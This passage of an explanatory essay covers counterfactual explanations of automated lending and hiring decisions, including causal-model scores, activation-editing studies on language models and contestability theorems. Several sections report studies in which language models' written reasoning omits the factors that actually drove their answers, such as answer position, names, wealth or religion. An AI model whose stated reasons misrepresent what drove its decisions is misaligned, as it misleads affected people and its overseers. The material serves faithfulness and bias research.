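Many of these effects are uncertain, so Galhotra and colleagues replace the yes-or-no contrast with a probability. Their system is called LEWIS, after David Lewis, and it needs only a record of inputs and decisions plus a diagram of which variables affect which. It calculates two main scores for a feature:

- The necessity score concerns people who have a favourable value of the feature and received a favourable decision. It is the probability that the decision would have been unfavourable if they had had the less favourable value.
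- The sufficiency score concerns people who have the less favourable value and received an unfavourable decision. It is the probability that the decision would have been favourable if they had had the better value.

In one example, a refused applicant called Maeve would have had a 28 per cent chance of approval if the loan had been for furniture. In the German credit data, a good credit history had a sufficiency score close to 1, meaning that improving a poor history would nearly always have turned a refusal into an approval. Its necessity score was low, because worsening a good history would seldom have undone an approval when the applicant had other strengths to make up for it.

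These probabilities concern what would have happened to people under conditions they never experienced, so nobody can find them by counting past cases. The paper's main result is that they can be calculated exactly from past data if two conditions hold. The first is that moving to the better value never turns an approval into a refusal. The second is that the diagram is correct and the data include enough variables to separate the feature's effect from the effects of related factors. Without the first condition, the data give only upper and lower limits.

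An invented set of 200 applicants shows how much depends on the diagram. An investigator has the lender's records but not its formula:

| | District 0 | District 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 54 of 75 approved | 15 of 25 approved |
| Lower income | 6 of 25 approved | 15 of 75 approved |
| Everyone | 60 of 100 approved | 30 of 100 approved |

A causal model lets the investigator estimate how many of the 70 people refused in district 1 would have been approved if they had lived in district 0. Suppose income affects where people can afford to live, but where they live doesn't affect their income. They would then have had the same incomes in district 0, so the investigator applies district 0's approval rates to district 1's mix of incomes. That gives 18 approvals among the 25 higher earners and 18 among the 75 lower earners, for a total of 36 instead of 30. The 6 extra approvals are 9 per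 cent of the 70 refusals, and this percentage is the sufficiency score of living in district 0.

Now suppose that living in district 1 lowers people's incomes, perhaps because there are few good jobs nearby. If the residents of district 1 had lived in district 0, they would have had its incomes as well as its approval rates, and 60 would have been approved. The extra 30 approvals are 43 per cent of the refusals. The necessity score rises from 17 to 50 per cent. Both calculations use the same table, which doesn't show whether district affects income or income affects district.

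Galhotra and colleagues tested their estimates on artificial data, for which they could compute the true scores. The estimates stayed within 5 per cent of the truth even when the data mildly violated the condition that a better value never hurts. That is good evidence for the arithmetic, but the researchers built the data from a causal diagram they already knew, and a real investigator would have to find the diagram first.

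### Who supplies the causal model?

More data would not always help. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) constructed two causal models that make the same predictions for every possible observation and experiment, but different predictions about what would have happened to a particular individual.

In a similar but simpler example, suppose that half the people in Ana's position owe 8 and half owe 12, and that the proportions are the same among those who have received a raise of 7. In one model, a raise doesn't change anyone's debt. In the other, people who would owe 12 without the raise owe 8 with it, and people who would owe 8 without it owe 12. Even an experiment that gave raises at random couldn't distinguish the models, because under both of them half the recipients would owe 8 and half would owe 12. But Ana owes 12, so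 after a raise of 7 she would score 29 and be refused under the first model, and score 31 and be approved under the second. To decide between the models, someone would have to observe the same person both with and without the raise.

The paper concludes that when an action affects a person's other features, nobody can in general guarantee recourse without knowing the true equations, whatever the amount or type of data. It proposes giving people a probability of success instead, either by averaging over many plausible sets of equations or by estimating an action's average effect on similar people. Both methods still require someone to supply the diagram.

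A lender that tells Ana to earn 8 more without using a causal model has still assumed that her debt would stay the same. This is a causal claim, and she is less likely to notice it than one stated in a model. Galhotra and colleagues reply similarly to critics of their method, arguing that every rival method relies on causal assumptions, often unstated ones. An explicit diagram at least gives people something to dispute. In practice, though, the lender is likely to draw it, and with the 200 applicants above, the direction of a single arrow would determine whether the district accounted for 9 or 43 per cent of the refusals.

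Ana's comparison with Ben doesn't require a causal model of how incomes, debts and addresses affect each other, because it concerns only what the program returned for two real forms. It shows that her address made the difference to the lender's decision, but not what would happen to her if she moved.

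## Does a true contrast describe the system's internal process?

Ana's comparison with Ben shows that her address changed the lender's decision. It doesn't show how the program used the address. The program deducts 10 points for district 1, but one that instead raised the threshold there from 30 to 40 would make the same decisions.

The deduction program gives Ana 22 points when she needs 30, and the threshold program gives her 32 when she needs 40. Under both, she is 8 points short and would get the loan with a different address. The two programs also agree on every other possible form, because taking 10 points off a score has the same effect as adding 10 to the threshold. Every true counterfactual explanation of one program's decisions is therefore also true of the other's, and we can't tell which program the lender uses by comparing forms.

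Such a contrast shows that the decision depends on the address, but not how the system uses it. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly distinguish explaining how a model works internally from explaining how it behaved in a particular case.

The difference between the two programs may not matter to Ana until the lender changes its rules. If the lender lowered its general threshold to 20, the deduction program would approve her, but the threshold program would still refuse her because it has a separate threshold for district 1. If the lender began charging more interest to people with lower scores, borrowers in district 1 would pay extra only under the deduction program.

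### A penalty that makes no difference

Cleo lives in district 1, earns 34 and owes 12. She scores 18, and the lender refuses her. In district 0 she would have scored 28, and the lender would still have refused her. Her district alone therefore made no difference to the decision, although the program took 10 points off her score because of it.

A search for counterfactual explanations could easily miss the deduction. Cleo could have got the loan with 12 more in income, or with 2 more in income and a different address. Ana's lender measures distance by dividing a change in income by 10 and counting a change of district as 1, so both alternatives have a distance of 1.2. If the search prefers to change few features, it will choose the change in income alone. The lender would then tell Cleo, truthfully, that she needed 12 more in income, without mentioning that she needed 10 of the 12 only because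 of where she lives.

If we ask about the score instead of the decision, her address fully explains why she scored 18 rather than 28. But even an explanation of the score can miss a step in the program. Suppose the program deducted 10 points for an address in district 1 and added them back a few lines later. The address would then affect nobody's final score, and only someone who read the code or checked the intermediate values would find the deduction. A sensible programmer wouldn't write this, but a neural network can learn something like it.

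### Does an explanation need a mechanism?

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) defends an interventionist account of causation. On this view, one thing causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second, and an explanation shows what would have happened if things had been different. "With 8 more income you would have been approved" meets that standard, whichever program the lender runs.

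Carl Craver argues in *Explaining the Brain* (2007) that to explain how a system does something, we have to describe its parts, what they do and how they are organised. A formula that predicts the system's behaviour perfectly may only describe what needs explaining. By this standard, someone who knew every contrast between the lender's forms would still have no explanation of how the lender's program works.

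The two accounts overlap. Craver also relies on interventions to decide which parts of a mechanism matter, and Woodward's test works on variables inside a program, such as the score, as well as on those on a form. If someone overwrites Ana's score with 35 and leaves her address alone, the deduction program approves her and the threshold program refuses her. So an interventionist can tell the programs apart too, but only by intervening somewhere other than the form.

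Work on automated decisions has mostly followed Woodward. Stefan Buijsman, in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (2022), used the interventionist account to say when one explanation of an algorithm is better than another, for instance because it is more accurate or holds for a wider range of cases. A rule that covers all applicants is therefore better than "8 more income", but the rule can still describe either program. Sam Baron argued in 2023 that counterfactual explanations can capture difference-makers under certain conditions, and Huang and Grote cite this result against critics who think that explanations of algorithms miss them. Even if Baron is right, an explanation could name everything that would have changed Cleo's decision on its own and still omit the deduction. (Whether people need to know about the mechanism to contest a decision is a separate question.)

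### Contrasts inside the system

Replacing a score with one from another real run is more informative than overwriting it with an arbitrary number. We run Ana's form and Ben's form through the program and record both scores. Then we run Ana's form again, but replace her score with Ben's just before the program compares it with the threshold. This distinguishes the deduction program from the threshold program, which no comparison of forms could do. In the deduction program, her score changes from 22 to 32 and she gets the loan. In the threshold program, she and Ben both have 32, so her score stays the same and the program refuses her again.

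Researchers can do the same with a neural network, although nothing inside it is labeled "score". A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers called activations. Researchers can record the activations for two texts that differ in one respect, then copy, add or remove the difference in another run. If the decision changes, they know that this part of the internal state can affect it, and at which layer.

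Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested such contrasts in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, using Google's Gemma-3-12B language model to decide on mortgages. They wrote 1,500 pairs of invented applications, identical except that one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with White Americans. The model approved 27.13 per cent of the applications with Black-associated names and 27.27 per cent of those with White-associated names. The two decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 in one direction and 10 in the other. For nearly every application, then, the correct contrast over inputs is that a different name would not have changed the decision.

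The names clearly changed the model's internal activations. Tripathy and Buckmann measured the average difference between the two sets of activations at each layer. The size of this difference was close to 0 in the first layer, grew to about 1,200 in the next-to-last and dropped to about 8 in the last.

They then added multiples of this difference to the activations for 32 approved applications with White-associated names, moving these activations towards the ones for Black-associated names. In the middle layers, adding 40 times the difference turned almost all the approvals into refusals. In the late layers, where the difference was largest, adding it had little effect. But when they took the difference from a late layer and added 10 times that amount in the middle, all 32 approvals became refusals. The model seems to have kept information about race that could affect a decision but that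 its later layers did not use. This is roughly like the program that deducts 10 points and then adds them back.

The effect was lopsided, because pushing refused applications with Black-associated names in the opposite direction produced hardly any approvals. In a second model, Qwen2.5, the imbalance was reversed, and in a third, Llama-3.1, the additions didn't reliably change decisions.

The experiment shows what the signal can do, which may differ from what it does without intervention. The average difference is about 1 per cent of the size of the activations, so adding it 40 times changes them by roughly 40 per cent, far more than a real change of name would. As a check, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the test using pairs of names from the same racial group, and far fewer decisions changed. But the differences in activations between those names were also much smaller, so the check changed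 the activations less.

They also could not identify which parts of the model carried the signal. They used sparse autoencoders, additional networks trained to break activations into features people can name, and found no feature related to race. The information may be spread across many features, or these autoencoders may have been too small to isolate it.

### What language models write about their decisions

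To find out why a language model made a decision, people can ask it or read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Researchers test these explanations by changing one thing in the input. If the answer changes, the explanation should mention what they changed.

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an influential early test in 2023, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe in their review of the evidence. Turpin's group arranged multiple-choice prompts so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the position. In later tests by Chen and colleagues, the prompt contained a suggested answer. Claude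 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. (Some researchers think that tests with planted hints overstate the problem.)

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) tested how the ordinary content of a question, rather than a planted hint, affects a model's answer. In one example, they asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When they swapped only the sexes, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never sex.

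To measure this, Matton and colleagues had another language model list the concepts in each question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They collected 50 answers to each version. A concept's effect is how much the distribution of answers shifts, so a concept can have a large effect without changing the most common answer. The measure can therefore detect effects that a yes-or-no contrast would miss, such as that of Cleo's address. They computed the correlation between each concept's effect and how often the explanations cited it. A correlation of 1 means that the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects.

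On 30 questions designed to bring out social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical questions they scored lower, at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. With so few questions the margins of error are wide (0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o on social bias), so the ranking of the models means little. Individual cases are more informative. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was generally incompetent. GPT-4o's explanations always cited the tasks the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03 on its answers, and never cited their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64.

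GPT-4o nearly always answered that the question could not be decided, and gave the ambiguity of the situation as its reason. But when the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, which left the situation just as ambiguous, it often picked the man who was asking for help. Its explanation had left out the effect of wealth, but this omission did not simply hide a prejudice. The mention of wealth had apparently made the model cautious, perhaps because its developers had trained it to avoid stereotypes as a safety measure.

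These tests cover only concepts that appear in a question and that someone thinks to vary. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for factors to test. A language model reads a few applications and proposes factors that might matter, and a program then tests each one on hundreds or thousands of altered applications. The program reports a factor if changing it shifts decisions significantly in one direction and the tested model's reasoning cites it in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision flipped.

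The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured loan applicants from minority religions by 3.7 percentage points, but cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and a minor concern in the other. Two Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone, a bias nobody had thought to check for. When the researchers planted secret biases in a model to test their method, the method detected 85 per cent of them.

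Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mentioned one factor related to race in 67.5 per cent of responses, while GPT-4.1's mentioned it in 6 per cent. But Grok's reasoning often mentioned an applicant's background only to dismiss it as irrelevant, so a mention is weak evidence that the factor influenced the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues say that comparing inputs and outputs is not enough to work out the exact causal pathway.

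We can test a contrastive reason even more directly when a model rejects an option because some fact is missing, by supplying the fact and asking again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did this with small open models answering factual questions. One model had to say which of several films had the director who died last. It ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying the director died in 2010, the model switched to that film. An irrelevant sentence of similar length didn't change its choice.

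In one of three experiments over many questions, the missing fact changed the choice significantly more often than an irrelevant sentence did. In the other two, which used different models or more options, it didn't. The most robust finding was that an irrelevant sentence affected the choice more when Rastogi added it to the rejected rival than to an option the model had never mentioned. In about 32 per cent of the specific complaints, the "missing" fact was already in the profile.

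### Explanations that predict but do not describe

The best evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour in similar cases. In their experiment, a second model is given a question, the first model's answer and a slightly different question. It predicts the first model's answer to the new question, once with the first model's explanation and once without. The score is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes. For example, if the explanation raises the proportion of correct predictions from 80 to 85 per cent, it removes a quarter of the errors and scores 25 per cent.

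The scores of 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, ranged from 11 to about 37 per cent over 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as heart disease and staff turnover. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

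Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations, depending on the model, misled all five models making predictions. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car continue, on the principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

Even a perfect score on this test would not show that an explanation describes the mechanism. An explanation that described the lender's deduction program as if it were the threshold program would let an observer predict every decision, but it would be wrong about how the program works. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) raises a similar worry that faithfulness tests may not distinguish a model that relies on its stated steps from one that reaches the same answer by unstated computation.

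Barez and colleagues cite a real example from Lindsey and colleagues. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. That account correctly predicts the answer, 95, but when researchers traced the model's activations, they found that it had partly relied on something like a memorised table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. Barez and colleagues want an explanation to identify all the causally important factors and how they relate, even if it doesn't cover every calculation, and this one left out a large part of the method.

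### Counterfactuals that models write about themselves

A lender that uses a language model could ask the model for a counterfactual explanation instead of searching for one. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works on problems small enough to ask the model about every possible case. In one, the model predicts from age and education whether someone earns more than $50,000, and 80 ages combined with 24 levels of education make 1,920 cases. The researchers could then use the full set of predictions to find the smallest change that would actually alter any one of them.

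When researchers simply asked seven models for a counterfactual, the answers changed the prediction 97 per cent of the time on average, but the changes were far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3, asked how a house would have to differ to be worth more than $1.5 million, returned the largest house in the dataset, with the most of everything, in 46 per cent of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the models made changes that were too small, and on the income problem only 36 per cent of them altered the prediction. A model that told Ana she needed 5 more income would be suggesting too small a change, and the lender would refuse her again when she reapplied.

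The models seem to have failed because they did not predict their own behaviour at all. In 30 samples of its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B treated the task as a question about some other model, and explicit instructions to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21 to 23 per cent. Poor arithmetic does not explain the failures, since o3 could compare distances perfectly. Erratic predictions do not explain them either, since in a test with one model, 91 per cent of the failed counterfactuals still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question.

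Larger models do better at some versions of the task. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos et al., 2026) asked ten models to edit a text, such as a film review, just enough to change their own verdict on it. Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that changed the verdict. When told to identify the key evidence before editing, the models made edits that more closely matched human judgements of what mattered but changed the verdict less often. An explanation can therefore become more convincing while becoming less accurate. Kalyvas and colleagues treat even the successful edits as evidence about behaviour rather than direct access to a model's internal reasoning.

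Training models to explain themselves better is harder than training them to answer questions, because there is no fixed set of correct explanations. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that whether an explanation is faithful depends on how that particular model decides, and training changes the model.

### Removing a bias from the inside

A model's activations may reveal a factor that its written reasons omit. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied models that decide which job applicants to interview. Given real résumés and an instruction not to discriminate, the models showed almost no bias. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as the employer's name and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent, interview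 rates differed by up to 12 per cent, consistently favouring Black over White applicants and women over men.

Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or sex in any of the written reasoning they checked. They looked especially closely at the reasoning for 63 résumés where changing the applicant's apparent race or sex flipped Claude 4 Sonnet's decision.

They then edited the activations of four open models. From a separate set of invented scenarios, they computed the average activations for Black and White people and took the difference as a direction associated with race. They did the same for sex. While a model processed a résumé, they moved its activations along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups. The gaps usually fell below 1 per cent and were always below 2.5 per cent. The edit also worked on résumés without names, where the only hint of race was an alumni network,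 such as that of Howard University, a historically Black institution.

Karvonen and Marks neutralised a signal that was already present, and most of the bias disappeared. This is better evidence about what a model normally does than the mortgage experiment, in which Tripathy and Buckmann added an unnaturally strong signal and showed that it could change decisions.

The edit still doesn't identify the mechanism. A direction computed from examples of Black and White people may carry other information that differs between the examples, and moving activations along it has side effects. One model, Gemma-3 12B, fell from 73.2 to 69.5 per cent on a broad test of knowledge. Acceptance rates also shifted by up to 1.8 per cent in settings with no bias to remove. If the edit reversed the decision on one applicant, that alone would not show whether race had decided the case or the edit had disturbed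 something else.

The method also detects only the biases that researchers test for. Karvonen and Marks tested two racial groups and two sexes, and a bias against older applicants, for example, would have needed its own examples and its own direction. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which companies that sell models rarely give to outsiders. Karvonen and Marks could read what Claude 4 Sonnet wrote about the 63 résumés, but they made their edits only in open models. A lender that rents a commercial model would usually be able to compare inputs and outputs and read the model's explanations, but not to check those explanations against its internal process.

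## Can one person's explanation reveal a systematic error?

Wachter and colleagues doubted that explaining individual decisions was a good way to find systematic bias, and expected large-scale statistical analysis to work better. But they thought an explanation could provide evidence of discrimination in a single case. If the altered data include a different race, the decision depended on race. However, an explanation that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it covers only some of the facts on which the decision depended.

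Their test on law students illustrates both points. The neural network predicted lower grades for Black students, and they generated explanations for five students, two Black and three white. At first the search treated race as an ordinary number, with 0 for white and 1 for Black, and returned meaningless values such as 0.3. They therefore ran it twice for each student, once with each race, and kept the closer result. To reach an average predicted grade, one Black student would have needed an LSAT score of 33.5 instead of 28, the other would have needed 35.8 instead of 28.5, and both would have had to be white. For the white students, the search changed only the LSAT score.

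The change of race in the Black students' explanations did some work. If the network had predicted the same grade without it, the search could have left race alone and found closer data with the same result. (This reasoning fails for the many search methods that settle for a close explanation instead of the closest, since their explanations can include changes that make no difference. To check, someone has to undo the change of race and run the model again.)

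The same network also made predictions for the white students, but nobody could have learned from their explanations that it used race. One white student had a below-average prediction. Changing that student's race to Black would presumably have lowered it further, so the search would not have selected that change, even if being white had raised the prediction.

### Two lenders, one sentence

Suppose Ana also applies to a stricter lender that ignores addresses. It scores applicants by subtracting half their debt from their income, and approves those who score 40 or more.

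| | Ana's lender | Stricter lender |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction for living in district 1 | 10 | none |
| Score needed | 30 | 40 |
| Ana's score | 22 | 32 |
| Ana with 8 more income | approved | approved |
| Ana with an address in district 0 | approved | refused |

Both lenders can truthfully write to Ana, "With 8 more income you would have been approved." If she thought the two kinds of lender were equally likely before opening the letter, she should still think so afterwards. More explanations about income and debt wouldn't help her tell the lenders apart either, because within district 1 both approve exactly those applicants whose income minus half their debt is at least 40.

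The district contrast distinguishes the two lenders. A different address would have been enough to get Ana the loan at her lender, but not at the stricter one.

Whether Ana can learn anything from a letter that doesn't mention her district depends on how the lender searched for an explanation. Her lender's search counts the extra income as a smaller change than a new address, so the letter cites income even though a different district would also have changed the decision. If another lender's search counted a new address as the smaller change, its letter would cite the address whenever moving would have been enough to change the decision. A letter that cited only income would then be good evidence that moving would not have been enough. But Ana could draw that conclusion only if she knew how the lender measured the size of a change and that the search was allowed to vary her district, and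 few applicants would know either.

Even a direct answer about the district can be falsely reassuring. Ana's lender takes 10 points off Cleo's score too, but it would have refused her in either district. It can therefore truthfully tell her that a different address would not have changed the decision, and the stricter lender would tell her the same thing.

The answer is yes for Ana, so she knows that her own refusal depended on her address. She doesn't yet know whether the same thing happens to other people, because a complicated model might penalise the district only within a narrow range of incomes. What she can infer about other applicants from one contrast depends on what she already knows about the model. If she learned that the lender applies one fixed formula to everyone, for example, she could conclude that the penalty recurs. She would still need to find out whether the penalty is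 an error, which depends on whether people in district 1 repay as reliably as similar people elsewhere.

### When an explanation conflicts with common sense

Applicants can't usually check a lender's repayment data, but they may notice that an explanation makes no sense. Selbst and Barocas argued in 2018 that explanations, combined with people's own intuitions, can help them contest decisions. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) worked out mathematically how much this combination can prove.

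They judge decisions by the decision-maker's own standard. A lender wants to approve people who will repay. It can't see the future, so it estimates each applicant's probability of repaying and approves those above a threshold. Suppose that the threshold is 80 per cent. The paper distinguishes four levels at which someone could find fault with Ana's refusal, from the strongest grounds to the weakest:

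- **Normative contestability:** Ana would in fact have repaid the loan.
- **Epistemic contestability:** Her data did not justify a refusal. For example, the lender put her chance of repaying at 70 per cent, but 90 per cent of people with her data repay.
- **Somewhere contestability:** The lender's model makes a wrong decision of this kind about some applicant similar to Ana, who may be real or imaginary.
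- **Somewhere inaccuracy:** The model's estimate for some similar applicant is wrong, but perhaps not by enough to change the decision. It might be 85 per cent when the truth is 95.

If the lender has Ana's data right, epistemic contestability implies the two levels below it. Normative contestability does not imply them, because Ana might repay even though most people with her data do not. Only the top two levels give the lender a reason to reverse her refusal. An error in a case similar to hers is a much weaker complaint, since most models make some errors.

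The intuitions the paper considers are rules of thumb. The continuity rule is that very similar people should receive the same decision. The monotonicity rule is that a change for the better, such as more income, should never lower someone's estimated chance of repaying. The reasons rule is that certain facts are enough to justify a decision. All these rules have exceptions. A lender may rightly approve an 18-year-old and refuse a similar 17-year-old, who can't legally sign the contract. Very high incomes sometimes come from unstable self-employment, and a high salary may not outweigh large debts. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the rule is correct in the case at hand, to give explanations their best chance of revealing a systematic error.

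### Counterfactuals and continuity

In one of the researchers' examples, a model trained on German credit data refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. It is strange that such a small change mattered, and stranger that the applicant needed to ask for more. The researchers chose this case because the applicant needed a smaller change to be approved than anyone else who was refused. The model was a decision tree that they had deliberately allowed to overfit, meaning that it learned accidental patterns in its training data. It was right 68 per cent of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70 per cent of the time.

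Their Theorem 1 concerns conflicts of this kind. If the continuity rule applies to a person and a nearby counterfactual version of that person, then the model makes a wrong decision somewhere nearby. For a refused applicant, the proof goes as follows:

1. The model refuses the applicant and approves the counterfactual version.
2. By the continuity rule, both deserve the same decision.
3. If both deserve approval, the refusal is wrong. If both deserve refusal, the approval is wrong.
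4. In either case, there is a wrong decision about the applicant or about someone very similar.

Nothing in the proof settles which of the two decisions is wrong. To show that the applicant's own refusal can be correct, the paper describes people by a single number between 0 and 1, which is also their true probability of repaying. The lender should approve anyone above 0.5. But its model doubles every number below 0.5 and, for the rest, subtracts twice the number from 2, so in practice it approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses an applicant at 0.2, who could point out that it would approve an almost identical person at 0.26. Something has gone wrong, but the error is the approval at 0.26. (The paper places the second person at exactly 0.25, where its formula would still give a refusal.)

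The continuity rule needs to be applied with care, because every threshold separates some people who are almost identical. An applicant who scores 29.9 at Ana's lender is 100 euros of income short of the threshold, and this would be true even if all the lender's decisions were right. A small gap therefore suggests an error only if the applicant has an independent reason to think that people on both sides of it deserve the same decision.

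Ana has such a reason if districts have no bearing on repayment. Ben has the same income and debt but is in district 0, so he and Ana would then deserve the same decision, yet the lender approved only Ben. By the reasoning of Theorem 1, one of the decisions is wrong, but it might be Ben's. The lender could drop the deduction and approve them both, or drop it and raise its threshold to 40, which would turn it into the stricter lender. The second change would end the unequal treatment, but Ana would still have no loan.

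### LIME and monotonicity

The other two theorems concern explanations that are not counterfactual. LIME, a method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, runs the model on many slightly altered copies of a person's data and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weight on a feature is an estimate of whether raising that feature raises or lowers the model's output for people like this one. For the applicant who asked for 1,344, LIME gave the size of the loan a positive weight, although larger loans are usually expected to be harder to get.

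Theorem 2 says that if LIME's weight points the wrong way and the weighted sum fits the model well enough, the model's estimates are wrong somewhere nearby. Suppose that a higher income never truly lowers the chance of repaying, but LIME's line falls as income rises. If the model were right about everyone nearby, its output could never fall with income. The closest that such an output can come to matching a falling line is to stay flat, and a flat output misses the line by a known amount, the variance of income's contribution to the weighted sum. If LIME's average squared error is smaller than that, the model's output must fall somewhere, and there it is wrong. (The proof assumes that LIME varies the features independently and stays within the neighbourhood.)

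Even then, every nearby decision may be correct. In the one-number example, the model gives someone at 0.6 an estimate of 0.8, and its estimates fall as the true chance of repaying rises. It still correctly approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7. An applicant in that range could prove that the model had learned the relationship backwards but would have no wrong decision to contest.

### Anchors and reasons

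Anchors, a later method by the same researchers, finds a condition, called an anchor, that is enough to keep the model's decision the same for nearly all similar cases. In the German data, a simpler decision tree refused all 83 training applicants who wanted loans of more than 31.5 months and had certain kinds of current account. Freiesleben and colleagues compare this anchor with a hypothetical reasons rule, that people in certain savings categories should receive loans of more than 31 months. Ten training applicants met the conditions of both.

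Theorem 3 states when such an overlap proves an error. Suppose the method makes 100 altered copies of an application and the anchor has an exception rate of 5 per cent. The model then approves at most five of the copies that fit the anchor. If more than five copies fit both the anchor and a correct rule that calls for approval, the model must have refused at least one it should have approved.

The paper again concludes that the error may lie elsewhere and the person's own decision may be correct. For the reasons rule, this conclusion is too weak. If a correct rule covers the applicant and calls for approval, then we can tell without an anchor that refusing the applicant was wrong. The paper's counterexample works only because its applicant falls outside the rule's range.

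Ana can still learn from an anchor how the model treats a whole class of similar cases, which she would not learn from a counterfactual. If the savings rule were correct, the tree would have wrongly refused all ten people in the overlap, which looks much more like a systematic error than one odd refusal does. But it is hard to find a rule that is both correct and precise enough to use.

The theorems largely don't cover discrimination, because Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately consider only errors by the decision-maker's own standard. If people in district 1 really did repay less often, deducting points for the district might not be an error by that standard, even if the district was a proxy for ethnicity. For errors that do count, they look to other evidence, such as disagreement among equally good models.

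### Three kinds of fault

Huang and Grote use a lower standard, under which information supports contestation if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, even if it does not justify overturning the decision. They examine how well counterfactual explanations meet this standard when the fault is discrimination, a pattern that does not fit the person, or wrong data.

Their example of discrimination is Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and applied for low-skill service jobs with employers that used an algorithm to screen applicants, partly on personality tests. A lawsuit argued that the tests were irrelevant to the work and led to the rejection of people with certain mental health conditions. Behm's case depended on one contrast being true: he would have been offered an interview if he had done better on the tests. But he also had to show that his illness had lowered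 his results and did not affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point. Another applicant could receive the same explanation and have no such reports.

A contrast that names a protected attribute needs less support. Huang and Grote imagine that Kenji would have been hired either with one more year of experience or if he were white. The employer's search ranks the extra year as the smaller change. They argue that Kenji should still be able to rely on the contrast about race, since there may be no sensible way to define the smallest change.

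This also deals with part of the problem that Theorem 1 raises. Kenji doesn't have to prove that he deserved the job. His complaint is that the employer decided on a forbidden basis, which is a reason to review the decision whatever the review concludes. He may still lose, because, as Wachter and colleagues note, the law sometimes accepts a justification for using a protected attribute. Huang and Grote say that his contrast, which concerns only him, does not show discrimination against his group as a whole. They add that a model with similar results for different groups can still discriminate against one person.

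Asking about one attribute at a time can miss discrimination. Suppose a woman who isn't white falls 8 points short of getting an interview, and the model adds 5 points for being white and 5 for being a man. Changing only her race or only her sex would not have got her the interview, but changing both would have. To rule out discrimination, someone has to check every combination of changes. If each attribute has one alternative value, three attributes give 7 combinations and ten give 1,023.

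Yaojun's case involves no forbidden attribute. A hospital's model predicts that he is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that he would not have been if he were not vegan. Diet is a reasonable thing to consider, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause anaemia. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, and patients with it tend to have too much iron. The model may be right about 95 per cent of people, but he now has a reason to think that he is among the other 5 per cent. (Thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue, so the prediction might still be correct for a reason the model never considered.)

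Yaojun's explanation comes closer than the others to revealing a systematic error. If the model always treats a vegan diet as a sign of low iron and has no information about thalassaemia, it will tend to overestimate the risk of low iron for every vegan with the disorder. Yaojun can infer this from one contrast because he knows why the pattern fails for him, and the reason applies to other people too. Without that medical knowledge, he would just find the explanation plausible. A statistical audit might also miss the problem, since few auditors would think to look at vegans with thalassaemia as a group.

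In the third case, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its system overstates her debt-to-income ratio. The cause may be a clerk's mistake, outdated data, or the wrong formula. If the bank tells Aisha that she needed a ratio below a certain figure, and she calculates that hers already was, she knows something is wrong. But the bank might send her a different contrast, perhaps about the size of her deposit, and then she would never find out. Huang and Grote think it would be easier and more reliable for the bank to show applicants their records and ask them to check for errors.

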